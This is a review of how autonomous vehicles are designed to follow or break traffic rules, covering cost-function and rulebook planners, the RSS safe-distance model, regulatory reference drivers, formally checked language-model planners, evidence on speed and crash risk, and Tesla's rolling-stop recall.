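Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle in its lane. When both edges of the lane were strict constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and traffic behind it was blocked. When the edges were soft constraints, which the car could cross at a penalty, it could get past. In a passing zone, where the penalty was low, it went round on the left. Where the oncoming lane was too dangerous, it could use the shoulder. The constraint against collisions stayed strict throughout, so the car would not pull out in front of oncoming traffic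 even when the penalty for crossing the line was low. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, extended the comparison to a real autonomous vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

The weights determine how much delay justifies breaking the law. If the penalty is 1 for each second behind the truck and 60 for crossing the line, the car crosses when it expects to wait more than a minute. If the penalty for crossing is 600, it waits up to ten minutes. A rulebook cannot make this trade-off because it ranks rules instead of weighting them. If lane keeping outranks blockage, the car never crosses, even if the truck stays all day. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the car will cross the line to gain the last centimetre of clearance. Weights avoid both extremes, but no statute specifies how many seconds of delay justify crossing a line.

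Gerdes and Thornton warn that setting a cost extremely high to make it act like a strict constraint can destabilize the calculation and produce abrupt steering. They describe an alternative, the slack variable, which keeps a constraint strict as long as some path satisfies all the constraints and turns it into a high cost only when no path does.

Slack variables let engineers distinguish breaking a rule out of necessity from breaking it for convenience. A car that uses one for the centre line waits behind a truck blocking its lane when it can lawfully stop, and crosses the line only if it comes upon the truck too late to stop. A car with an ordinary penalty for crossing the line may cross in both cases.

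*Designing Ethical Self Driving Cars*, an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, supports the narrower permission. It accepts crossing a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist when there is no oncoming traffic, but holds that avoiding a collision is the only good reason for an autonomous vehicle to break the law. By that test, the car should wait behind the truck. It also rejects the idea that a car should speed because people do.

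### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A third design fixes the form of a rule but leaves its numbers open. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes such a design, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS expresses the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically, starting from rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken".

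"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" favors a formal rule over a record of safe driving because such a record would take too long to build. To show that a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours, a company would need to drive it about 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance is:

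d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to *a* before it responds and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Like the Munich formula, this formula subtracts the front car's braking distance from the distance the rear car needs to react and stop. It is more cautious because the Munich formula assumes the rear car keeps a constant speed while reacting. If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again.

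The response time has a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 108 km/h, with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

| Response time ρ | Safe distance | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 31 m | 1.0 |
| 1 s | 60 m | 2.0 |
| 2 s | 104 m | 3.5 |

Raising the response time from one second to two adds 44 metres to the required following distance. The rear car covers 30 of these at its original speed and 3 by accelerating, and needs the other 11 to brake from its higher speed.

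The safe distance also depends on *B*, the hardest the car ahead is assumed to brake. With a response time of one second, raising *B* from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the safe distance from 60 to 71 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 116 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. But if *B* is set too low, the front car may brake harder than assumed, and RSS then no longer guarantees that the rear car can avoid hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

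The 2017 proposal does not take the values from human drivers, but *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a study that calibrated it on naturalistic driving data. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving, and that this distinction depends on what a particular society accepts. Calibration is therefore risky. If engineers adjust ρ and *B* until most recorded gaps count as safe, the formula will permit tailgating.

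Data can also determine who has to avoid whom. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps a fixed safety condition but learns from real driving how much each party does to avoid the other. The car can then be less cautious than if it assumed the worst of everybody. The method could also carry over unfair habits, for example if pedestrians in the recordings usually jumped back to let cars through.

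### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without continuous human supervision. It requires the system to avoid any collision that a "competent and careful" human driver could have prevented. Testers can identify these collisions by simulating a reference driver model in the same situation as the system. If the model avoids the crash, the system must avoid it too.

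The regulation, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), offers two such models. The first detects a vehicle cutting in once that vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so at 60 km/h the car travels 19 metres before it brakes. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

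The second model brakes harder as the danger grows, at up to 4 m/s² when a situation looks risky and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

It is unclear which drivers the first model represents. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found that the regulation gives no source or reason for its values, although a document from the Japanese carmakers' association provides some background. They tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their cars over two years. In each case another vehicle had cut in sharply and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each case, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead.

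The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second usually braked much earlier than they did, perhaps because it overreacts to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent and careful enough and that the second is too careful.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the first model because every volunteer in the sample had avoided a crash, and the selection excluded events involving distraction. Still, a model used as a legal standard for careful driving should not crash where attentive volunteers did not. The test situations also affect the result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared real traffic situations with the simplified versions that the regulation assumes and found that the simplification can change how the driver models perform.

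Waymo's reference driver has a clearer origin. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the company's system with NIEON, a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. Waymo fitted NIEON's response time to human drivers whose eyes were on the road when a conflict arose:

response time = fixed part + slope × time the danger takes to become clear

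Lowering the fixed part makes the simulated driver quicker, which is roughly like choosing a better percentile of the population. Waymo can therefore make its test stricter or more lenient. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company calibrated models on human crashes and near-crashes for a different purpose, to predict how other road users would react to its cars. Those models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

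Reference drivers improve on plain imitation because engineers can leave out distracted and drunk drivers. But the models described here cover only how a driver responds once a danger appears. A car could react as well as NIEON while driving 10 mph over the limit, so a test of reactions does not show that a car is driving lawfully.

### Learned proposals with a formal check

A learned system can also propose what to do while a separate program checks the proposal against formal rules. Waymo's onboard checking layer resembles this arrangement. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model makes the proposals. The software describes the traffic to the model in words, and the model returns three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane", in order of preference. The software then turns each pair into a temporal-logic formula and can add German traffic rules in the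 same notation. These rules require vehicles to keep a safe distance, obey the speed limit and avoid needless braking.

The check uses reachability analysis. A program computes every position and speed the car could reach while carrying out the action, then removes those that would cause a collision or break a rule. If none remain at some point in the planning period, the program rejects the action and tries the next. If all three fail, the car makes an emergency stop.

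In simulation, Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that has no formal check. The table gives the results for 30 runs on a busy four-lane motorway, each lasting six seconds (30 time steps).

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with no collision and no broken rule | Distance covered | Steps in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 | 95 m | not applicable |
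| SanDRA, expecting likely movements, no traffic rules | 73% | 10.9 | 94 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, expecting likely movements, with traffic rules | 97% | 19.9 | 68 m | 25% |
| SanDRA, allowing for all possible movements, no traffic rules | 100% | 14.1 | 89 m | 7% |
| SanDRA, allowing for all possible movements, with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70 m | 27% |

The collision check alone eliminated crashes when it allowed for everything other vehicles might do. Adding the traffic rules made the driving more lawful but much slower, with nearly four times as much emergency braking. Most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it spent a large share of the six seconds braking. The slowdown and extra braking would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic. Even the best version broke a rule in about nine steps out of 30. The most common breach was needless braking, which Lin and colleagues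 attribute to the larger gaps the car keeps when it allows for every possible movement.

In one case at a German junction, none of the language model's three suggestions passed the checks, so the car made an emergency stop. It had been approaching at 7.7 metres per second under the instruction "drive faster". The model suggested accelerating into the right lane, then moving there at constant speed, and finally slowing down in its own lane. The first two would have led to a collision. The third was safe but failed the rule check because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. SanDRA's formula counts an emergency stop as a justification for abrupt braking, so the car's last resort is lawful by definition.

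With a rulebook, the vehicle would instead have compared how badly each option broke the rules and chosen the least bad one. That is more flexible than always stopping, but someone has to decide beforehand whether following too closely is worse than braking sharply.

SanDRA can learn from human practice through training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on the highD recordings and tested them on 800 urban scenarios from another collection, MONA. For both models, at least one of the three suggestions was free of collisions in more than 99% of scenarios. The researchers left traffic rules out of this test because many of the recorded drivers had broken them, so the result does not measure whether the suggestions were lawful.

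The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o, the larger of the two language models, took 5.56 seconds to answer. A small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible pairs of actions was faster than querying either model, so the language model's contribution is to help choose among the safe actions. That help may be worth having, but a car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres in the time GPT-4o takes to answer.

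*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) reverses the arrangement. An ordinary planner proposes paths, and a neural network trained on formal rules helps it choose among them. The planner looks only two seconds ahead, so it may start to overtake a long lorry and detect an upcoming no-overtaking sign too late. The network learns by trial and error which situations tend to lead to violations later. Its reward is robustness, the measure of how far a path is from breaking a rule. The planner then includes the network's estimate in its cost function.

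Huang and colleagues ranked safe distance first among three German motorway rules, followed by the no-overtaking sign and the ban on driving faster than traffic to the left. They used 100 highD scenarios and added the signs by hand. In their example, the network reacted to the sign from about 70 metres away, and a planner without it reacted from 50. The network also reacted earlier when the car was further to the left, as a good driver would.

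Some of the extra 20 metres may come from detection range rather than learning, because the baseline could detect the sign only from 50 metres, while the network was given the sign's distance from up to 100 metres. Huang and colleagues also give no violation rates, so their results show that the network takes the sign into account earlier, but not how many violations this prevents. The network performed worst on the rule about traffic on the left, which depends on how several vehicles interact.

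### Who chooses, and who can check

All of these designs still need someone to make choices that neither the law nor the recordings supply. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. The car cannot avoid hitting one of them. If its rulebook treats all collisions alike, it swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If the rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which protects the company from blame but makes the crash harder. Censi and colleagues say that national or global regulations, not engineers, should settle this choice after public debate.

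Regulators have been more reluctant to say which drivers count as competent. Proposed wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. It would not presume that any one approach is better than the others. Two companies could then measure their cars against different drivers and both comply. That leaves room for better driver models than the two in Regulation 157, but it also lets a company choose a model that its car can outperform.

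The main objection to hybrids is that their weights can conceal a decision to break the law. If a company writes the rule "cross solid lines when the wait exceeds a minute", anyone can challenge it, but few people would recognise the same decision when it is made by setting one weight to 60 and another to 1. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that the trade-offs in a cost function can obscure which goals matter most. They reply that writing priorities as costs and constraints lets programmers, regulators and road users discuss them openly.

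The reply works best when the constraints are ranked. A regulator who reads "clearance above lane keeping" can see that the car will cross a lane line to give a truck more room, and can object. A purely imitative system might cross the same line without containing an explicit ranking. The reply is weaker when the constraints have numerical weights, because a reader can't interpret a weight of 60 without knowing the weight given to a second of waiting.

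Even a rulebook can contain weights. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and in one of their experiments, changing a single weight altered where the car changed lanes before a junction. A rulebook with 200 rules in a dozen groups would average about 17 rules per group. Huang and colleagues ranked their three rules, but in training they gave each rule a weight of 10 and progress towards the destination a weight of 8, so the network could learn to trade compliance for progress. An inspector who wants to know what a car will do behind a double-parked truck needs these weights and any learned clearances as well as the published ranking of the rules, and would also benefit from testing the car in that situation.

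## Is it safer to obey the law or to drive like the surrounding traffic?

Suppose the limit on a rural road is 50 mph and most of the traffic travels at 55. An autonomous car can keep to 50 or match the other cars. Some people argue that a car at 50 is a hazard, because other drivers come up behind it, brake and change lanes to get past. Others argue that a car at 55 takes the same risks as those drivers and will have the same kinds of crashes. Both could be right, so the safer choice depends on which effect is larger. The answer may also differ between speed limits and other rules.

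Consumerist's *The Real Problem With Self-Driving Cars* is an early statement of the case for driving like the surrounding traffic. It cites a Carnegie Mellon professor who said that humans "know when to bend the rules and when to break the rules". Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) make a milder case in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*. They expect mixed traffic to be safer if human drivers can understand what the automated cars are doing. That doesn't necessarily favour speeding, since a car that always keeps to the limit is easy to understand.

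If a lawful car drives at 50 mph while 600 vehicles an hour travel in its direction at 55 mph, about 55 of them (600 × 5/55) overtake it each hour, or roughly one a mile. Each pass gives someone a chance to make a mistake, but the two cars differ in speed by only 5 mph, whereas a car that hits a pedestrian or a tree does so at its full speed.

### When traffic speeds up

The best evidence on speed comes from roads where the authorities changed the limit or its enforcement and left the road itself alone. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury accidents from such studies. They fitted a power model:

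accidents after / accidents before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)^α

Deaths are estimated to vary with mean speed raised to the power of 5.5, and injury accidents with mean speed raised to the power of 3.9. By these estimates, a 10% rise in mean speed increases deaths by 69% (1.1^5.5 ≈ 1.69) and injury accidents by 45%.

An exponential model fits the data about as well. In that model, each extra kilometre per hour increases deaths by about 8% and injury accidents by about 6%, so a 10% rise in speed increases both by a larger percentage on faster roads.

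| Rise in mean speed | Deaths, power model | Deaths, exponential model | Injury accidents, power model | Injury accidents, exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 33 mph | +69% | +47% | +45% | +34% |
| 50 to 55 mph | +69% | +90% | +45% | +62% |

The exact figures are uncertain. A simple weighted average of the 18 estimates for deaths gives an exponent of 4.4, which would make the increase 52%. The models are also least reliable on motorways. When Elvik and colleagues included the fastest roads, their figures implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. They did not believe this, so they consider the results for roads with initial speeds up to 95 km/h more robust.

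The direction of the effect is much less doubtful. When Norway cut the speed limit from 80 to 70 km/h on 741 kilometres of road, mean speed fell from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h and injury accidents fell by 18%. When Hungary raised a speed limit from 80 to 90 km/h, mean speed rose by only 2.1 km/h, but deaths rose by 13%.

Speed still matters for a machine that reacts quickly and never looks away. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop from 50 mph in 42 metres. If the same car is travelling at 55 mph when an obstacle appears 42 metres ahead, it hits the obstacle at about 24 mph. Elvik and colleagues suggest that better safety systems may have made accidents more sensitive to speed for a similar reason. A car with modern brakes may just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, while an older car would have crashed at both speeds.

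These figures describe what happens when all the traffic speeds up, whereas an autonomous car chooses only its own speed. Elvik and colleagues therefore re-analysed three Australian studies of individual drivers and found a relationship of the same shape, perhaps slightly weaker. They agree with the researcher Hauer that the studies did not control for what kind of person was driving and may have overestimated relative risk because of how they calculated it.

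The first criticism matters for a machine because people who speed often take other risks too. NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026) reports that 37% of speeding drivers in fatal American crashes in 2024 were over the usual alcohol limit, compared with 17% of the other drivers. Speeding drivers were also about twice as likely to have no valid licence. An autonomous car can match these drivers' speed at 55 mph without the added risk from alcohol. The studies of changed limits largely avoid this problem because mostly the same people use the road before and after the change.

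In 2024, 11,288 Americans died in speeding-related crashes, 29% of all road deaths. The early estimate for 2025 is 10,035, down 11%, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reminds Drivers that Speeding Catches Up with You* (2026). A crash counts as speeding-related if any driver was charged with speeding, or if police named racing, exceeding the limit or driving too fast for the conditions as a factor. The total therefore includes deaths in some crashes that speed did not cause.

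NHTSA's count of speeding drivers in fatal crashes probably also leaves out a lot of mild speeding. The agency classed only 19% of drivers in fatal crashes as speeding, although more than half of American traffic exceeds the limit. Unless speeding makes fatal crashes less likely, police must be overlooking many drivers who were only slightly over the limit. The studies of changed speed limits are therefore better evidence than this count for the risk of going 5 mph over.

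Only 13% of the speeding-related deaths happened on interstate highways, where the case for keeping up with traffic is most plausible. On icy roads, 38% of drivers in fatal crashes were speeding by NHTSA's definition, which includes driving too fast for the conditions, even within the posted limit.

### Are slow cars dangerous?

The idea that slow cars are dangerous comes in large part from a 1964 study by David Solomon. *Speed as a Risk Factor in Serious Run-off-Road Crashes*, by Davis, Davuluri and Pei, reviews it along with later work. Solomon collected the speeds of about 10,000 vehicles that had crashed on some 600 miles of American highway and compared them with the speeds of ordinary traffic. Crash rates followed a U-shaped curve, high for both slow and fast vehicles. In daytime, the safest vehicles were going about 10 mph faster than average. Vehicles going 30 mph slower than average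 crashed about 300 times as often as the safest ones.

The curve would be a serious objection to cars that obey the law in fast traffic if it were right, but Solomon included vehicles that had slowed to turn among those that crashed and left them out of the comparison group. A driver hit while slowing to turn left would therefore appear in the data as a slow driver, even if the turn was the real danger. Later studies that found the same curve had a similar problem, because they compared crashes in congested traffic with speeds in traffic that was probably flowing freely.

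The speeds were also unreliable, since many came from drivers, witnesses and police officers after the crash. Such errors can produce a U-shaped curve even when speed has no effect on risk. Suppose 90% of vehicles travel at 60 mph, 5% at 50 and 5% at 70, and all are equally likely to crash. Out of 100 that crash, 90 were going 60. If police record 9 of those as going 50 and another 9 as going 70, the records show 14 crashed vehicles at 50 mph instead of 5, 72 at 60 instead of 90, and 14 at 70 instead of 5. Slow and fast vehicles then each appear 3.5 times as likely to crash as those going 60.

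Studies with better data found less danger in driving slowly. In 1971, West and Dunn sent teams to crash sites to reconstruct the vehicles' speeds. They still found a U-shaped curve, but the slowest vehicles crashed only about six times as often as those near the average speed. Researchers in Adelaide later studied 151 vehicles in serious crashes on roads with a 60 km/h limit, comparing each with four others measured at the same site in similar conditions. They excluded vehicles slowing to turn. Risk increased above 60 km/h, but slower vehicles had no extra risk. A later Adelaide study of rural roads found the same pattern.

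Davis and colleagues also found no U-shaped curve in ten crashes from Adelaide and ten from Minnesota. But in all of these crashes a vehicle ran off the road, so they are a weak test of whether other drivers run into slow cars. The Adelaide studies are stronger evidence here because they covered several kinds of crash. Overall, there is only weak evidence that a car going 5 mph slower than the traffic is in much more danger. This conclusion doesn't apply to a car going 30 mph slower, but a car would rarely have to drive that slowly to obey the limit.

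### Does variation in speed cause crashes?

A second argument is that differences in speed make traffic as a whole more dangerous. In 1985, Lave compared American states and found more fatal crashes where speeds varied more, but no link with average speed. Nassiri and Mohammadpour (2023), in *Investigating speed-safety association*, cite similar later work under the slogan "variance kills, not speed". If this is right, a lawful car could make a road more dangerous by driving at a different speed from the cars around it.

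But Davis, Davuluri and Pei (2006) point out in *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* that speed variation can be correlated with crashes even when slower driving is always safer. Suppose each driver's risk rises with the fourth power of speed, and the average risk is 1 when everyone drives at 60 mph. If half slow down to 50 and half speed up to 70, the slow drivers' risk falls to 0.48 and the fast drivers' rises to 1.85. The average rises to 1.17 although mean speed hasn't changed, and the increase comes entirely from the fast drivers.

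Much of the research also measures a different kind of variation from speed differences between neighbouring cars. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Speed Crash Modification Factors (CMFs) Using SHRP2 Roadway Information Database* (2024) used data on about 46,000 crashes in Washington and North Carolina. Speed variation was the speed measure most closely linked to crashes on rural highways and freeways. But the study calculated speeds from average travel times over five-minute periods, so a road with a daily traffic jam would show high variation even if every car always matched its neighbours' speed.

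*Segment level safety analysis using lane-changing behavior and driving volatility features* (Han and Abdel-Aty, 2025) has a similar limitation. The study tracked connected cars in Hillsborough County, Florida.

It linked rear-end crashes to fluctuating speeds in stop-and-go traffic, which result more from congestion than from lawful driving. It also linked aggressive speeding to speeding crashes.

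Better evidence for the argument comes from *Investigating the relationship between speed variability measures and road safety*, which measured the speeds of freely moving vehicles on 150 residential street segments in Saskatoon, Canada. Crashes were more frequent on segments where speeds varied more relative to their average. This measure is much closer to the real speed differences between cars, but it still doesn't show whether the slow cars or the fast ones caused the crashes. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, concluded that more variation goes with more accidents, but that nobody could yet express the relationship as a formula.

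The findings also depend on which crashes a researcher counts. On rural highways in Iran's Tehran province, Nassiri and Mohammadpour found that higher mean speeds went with fewer crashes that only damaged property, but with more severe ones. Slow, heavy traffic had more tailgating, which led to minor collisions. A researcher who counted all crashes equally could therefore conclude that speed is harmless.

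The effect of lawful cars on speed variation would also change as they became more common. If a share *p* of cars travels at 50 mph and the rest at 55, the variance of speed is 25*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when half the cars are lawful. With that mix, mean speed is 52.5 mph, about 4.5% lower than when everyone drove at 55, and the power model predicts 23% fewer deaths. The lawful cars would make the road more dangerous only if the harm from the extra variation outweighed that whole gain. On a road with one lane each way, they would slow the drivers stuck behind them, which reduces variation but may provoke risky overtaking.

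### What the crash records of autonomous fleets show

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash data for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026 its analysis covered more than 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. All these figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

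The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. That result is probably based on few crashes, because even by the end of 2025 Austin accounted for only 10.7 million of the 170.7 million miles on Waymo's safety page.

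The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Human Progress lists some of the reductions: 96% for injury crashes at intersections, 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for crashes involving pedestrians and 74% for side impacts. The intersection result is encouraging because a car that always stops fully might be expected to confuse people there.

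If lawful driving causes crashes, many of them should be rear-end collisions in which a human driver hits the autonomous car. Waymo's headline totals don't count these separately, but they do limit how many there can be. Suppose human drivers are struck from behind in 15% of their injury crashes, or about 154 of the 1,026. Waymo's cars would be struck more often only if such collisions made up more than 83% of their roughly 185 injury crashes. The totals don't rule this out, but even then there would be at most about 31 extra rear-end collisions, compared with about 840 fewer injury crashes overall.

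Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off. But blame is a poor way to settle whether it is safer to obey the law or to drive like the surrounding traffic, because a car that stops where drivers don't expect it to can get hit more often without ever being at fault.

None of this shows whether obeying the law made Waymo's cars safer. The cars also have sensors all round, react quickly and never drive drunk or tired. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. They also don't follow the law alone, since a learned system proposes each path. These differences could easily hide any effect of obeying the law. For example, if keeping to the speed limit caused 10% more injury crashes, dropping the policy would raise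 Waymo's reduction in those crashes only from 82% to about 84%.

A comparison with Tesla's driver-assistance system would not help, because a human supervises it and the two companies' cars differ in many ways besides speed.

### Simulations of mixed traffic

Unlike a comparison of fleets, a simulation can change one thing at a time. The SanDRA experiment on a simulated motorway came close to comparing lawful with unlawful driving. Adding traffic rules prevented most of the crashes that happened when the system expected other vehicles to make only likely movements. But the rules covered both speed and following distance, so the experiment does not show which helped. The six-second runs were also too short for a driver to lose patience behind a slow car and attempt a bad overtake.

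*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) describes simulations of a human driver following an automated car that gave varying weight to the human's interests. The human followed an "altruistic" car considerably more closely than an "egoistic" one. The researchers count this as better traffic flow and suggest that the human trusted the altruistic car more. But it may be less safe, because a driver who follows more closely has less room to stop. A car can be considerate or selfish while obeying the law, so the experiment doesn't show whether obeying the law is safer.

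How well a simulation can answer this question depends on how realistically it models human drivers. If the simulated drivers never tailgate a slow car out of annoyance, a law-abiding car will look safe even if it isn't, and if they are too aggressive, it will look dangerous. Calvert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, finds that existing simulation platforms fall short of what research on mixed traffic needs.

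### The answer depends on the rule

On town streets, the evidence favours keeping to the speed limit. A faster car does more harm to anyone it hits, and pedestrians don't benefit when it keeps up with traffic. The case is less certain on motorways, because models relating speed to deaths are unreliable there and fewer pedestrians need protection. But drivers on British motorways already pass lorries limited to 56 mph. A car keeping to the 70 mph limit in the left lane is faster than those lorries, so it seems unlikely to be an unusual danger.

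The safest following distance may be longer than the law requires or ordinary drivers leave. At 108 km/h, an automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds can lawfully follow 9 metres behind a car with equal brakes. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car must brake just as hard, and the human driver behind it has to react in time. With a gap of 45 metres, the automated car could stop safely while braking at less than 5 m/s², which gives the driver behind more time. Other drivers will sometimes move into the gap, but the car can drop back.

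Full stops are harder to judge. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may run into it when it stops. These collisions usually happen at low speed, and the autonomous car can lawfully reduce the risk by braking early and smoothly. Rolling through saves a little time and may avoid some of these collisions, but it leaves the car less time to react to a pedestrian its sensors detect late. None of the fleet data separate these effects.

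Obeying the rule against crossing a solid line can create a hazard. A car that waits behind a broken-down lorry on a fast road becomes another stationary obstacle, and drivers may swerve around both. But crossing the line risks a head-on collision, which is far worse than a bump from behind. The safer choice depends on how far the car can see and how fast the traffic is moving, so a study that found lawful speeds safer would not show whether waiting is safer than crossing.

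### An experiment that varies only the speed

To isolate the effect of speed, a company could run identical cars with the same software on the same roads and randomly assign each car a speed policy every day. Half would keep to the posted limit. The others would match the surrounding traffic, up to 10% over the limit. The company would count only the miles on which the traffic was speeding, and record rear-end collisions separately from other crashes.

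The experiment would need a lot of driving. Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, each group would need about 140 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 45% difference in injury crashes, the increase that the power model predicts for a 10% rise in speed. Together, the groups would drive slightly more than the total in Waymo's latest analysis. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 2.4 billion miles per group. Tracking near-misses and hard braking by the cars behind would show differences in rear-end conflicts sooner, but would be a poorer guide to how badly people get hurt.

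The company would also need permission to speed, and people on the pavement would face faster cars without having agreed to it. Researchers could lawfully study changes in speed limits instead. When Norway cut its limit by 10 km/h, traffic slowed by only 4.1 km/h. A fleet that always drove at the limit would have slowed by the full 10 km/h, making it 5.9 km/h slower relative to other traffic than before. Researchers could compare the fleet's crashes before and after such a change with those on similar roads where the limit stayed the same. If driving slower than traffic causes conflicts, other drivers should hit the fleet's cars from behind more often after the change. If absolute speed matters more, the fleet's injury crashes should fall overall.

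## What happened when deployed vehicles broke traffic rules

Cars with automated driving or driver assistance have broken traffic rules on public roads, leading to recalls, tickets and one ban. Many of these violations don't help settle whether a car should take its limits from the law or from drivers. A car that runs a red light because its software misjudged the signal breaks a limit it should have under either approach. The informative cases are those in which a company programmed a car to break a rule, or knew that its cars kept breaking one and let them continue.

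### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" setting to a limited group of customers testing Full Self-Driving (Beta), its driver-assistance system. Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The owner had to have turned the setting on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, and it had to have a clear enough view. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

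The owner also had to choose the "Assertive" driving profile over "Average" or "Chill", according to Motor Authority. The system was Level 2, so a human was supervising and could brake.

Tesla's rolling-stop feature is close to the best case for copying drivers at stop signs. It implements Alain Kornhauser's argument, since the car skips the stop only when it has already looked. It also avoids the problem that trapped Google's car in 2009, because the car rolls only when nobody else is waiting. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car slowed to about 2 mph and that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Even at 5.6 mph, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within about 1.2 metres.

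The conditions were met whenever the software detected nobody, even if someone was there. A full stop gives the sensors and the human supervisor a little longer to notice a cyclist they missed, which is a good reason to stop. The recall report lists a possible increase in collisions but doesn't estimate its size, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the setting with a software update. The recall report lists all of them as defective although the software worked as intended, so a "defect" for recall purposes can be a deliberate design decision.

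The setting was easy to challenge because Tesla had written it explicitly in code. If the end-to-end network that later replaced much of Tesla's explicit code had learned the same behavior from recordings, a regulator would have had to discover it by watching cars at junctions.

### Speeding in school zones

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes the cars as having an automated driving system, so this is not a driver-assistance case. The agency counts four incidents and no crashes. Three of the incidents come from social media videos that the petitioner supplied.

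The speeding claim is still an allegation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, which gives it until about 21 January 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Granting it would start a formal defect investigation, which could end in a recall. NHTSA estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars, but Lambert suspects that this includes registered cars that are not yet carrying passengers. Four incidents and an uncertain fleet size are not enough to calculate a rate of speeding.

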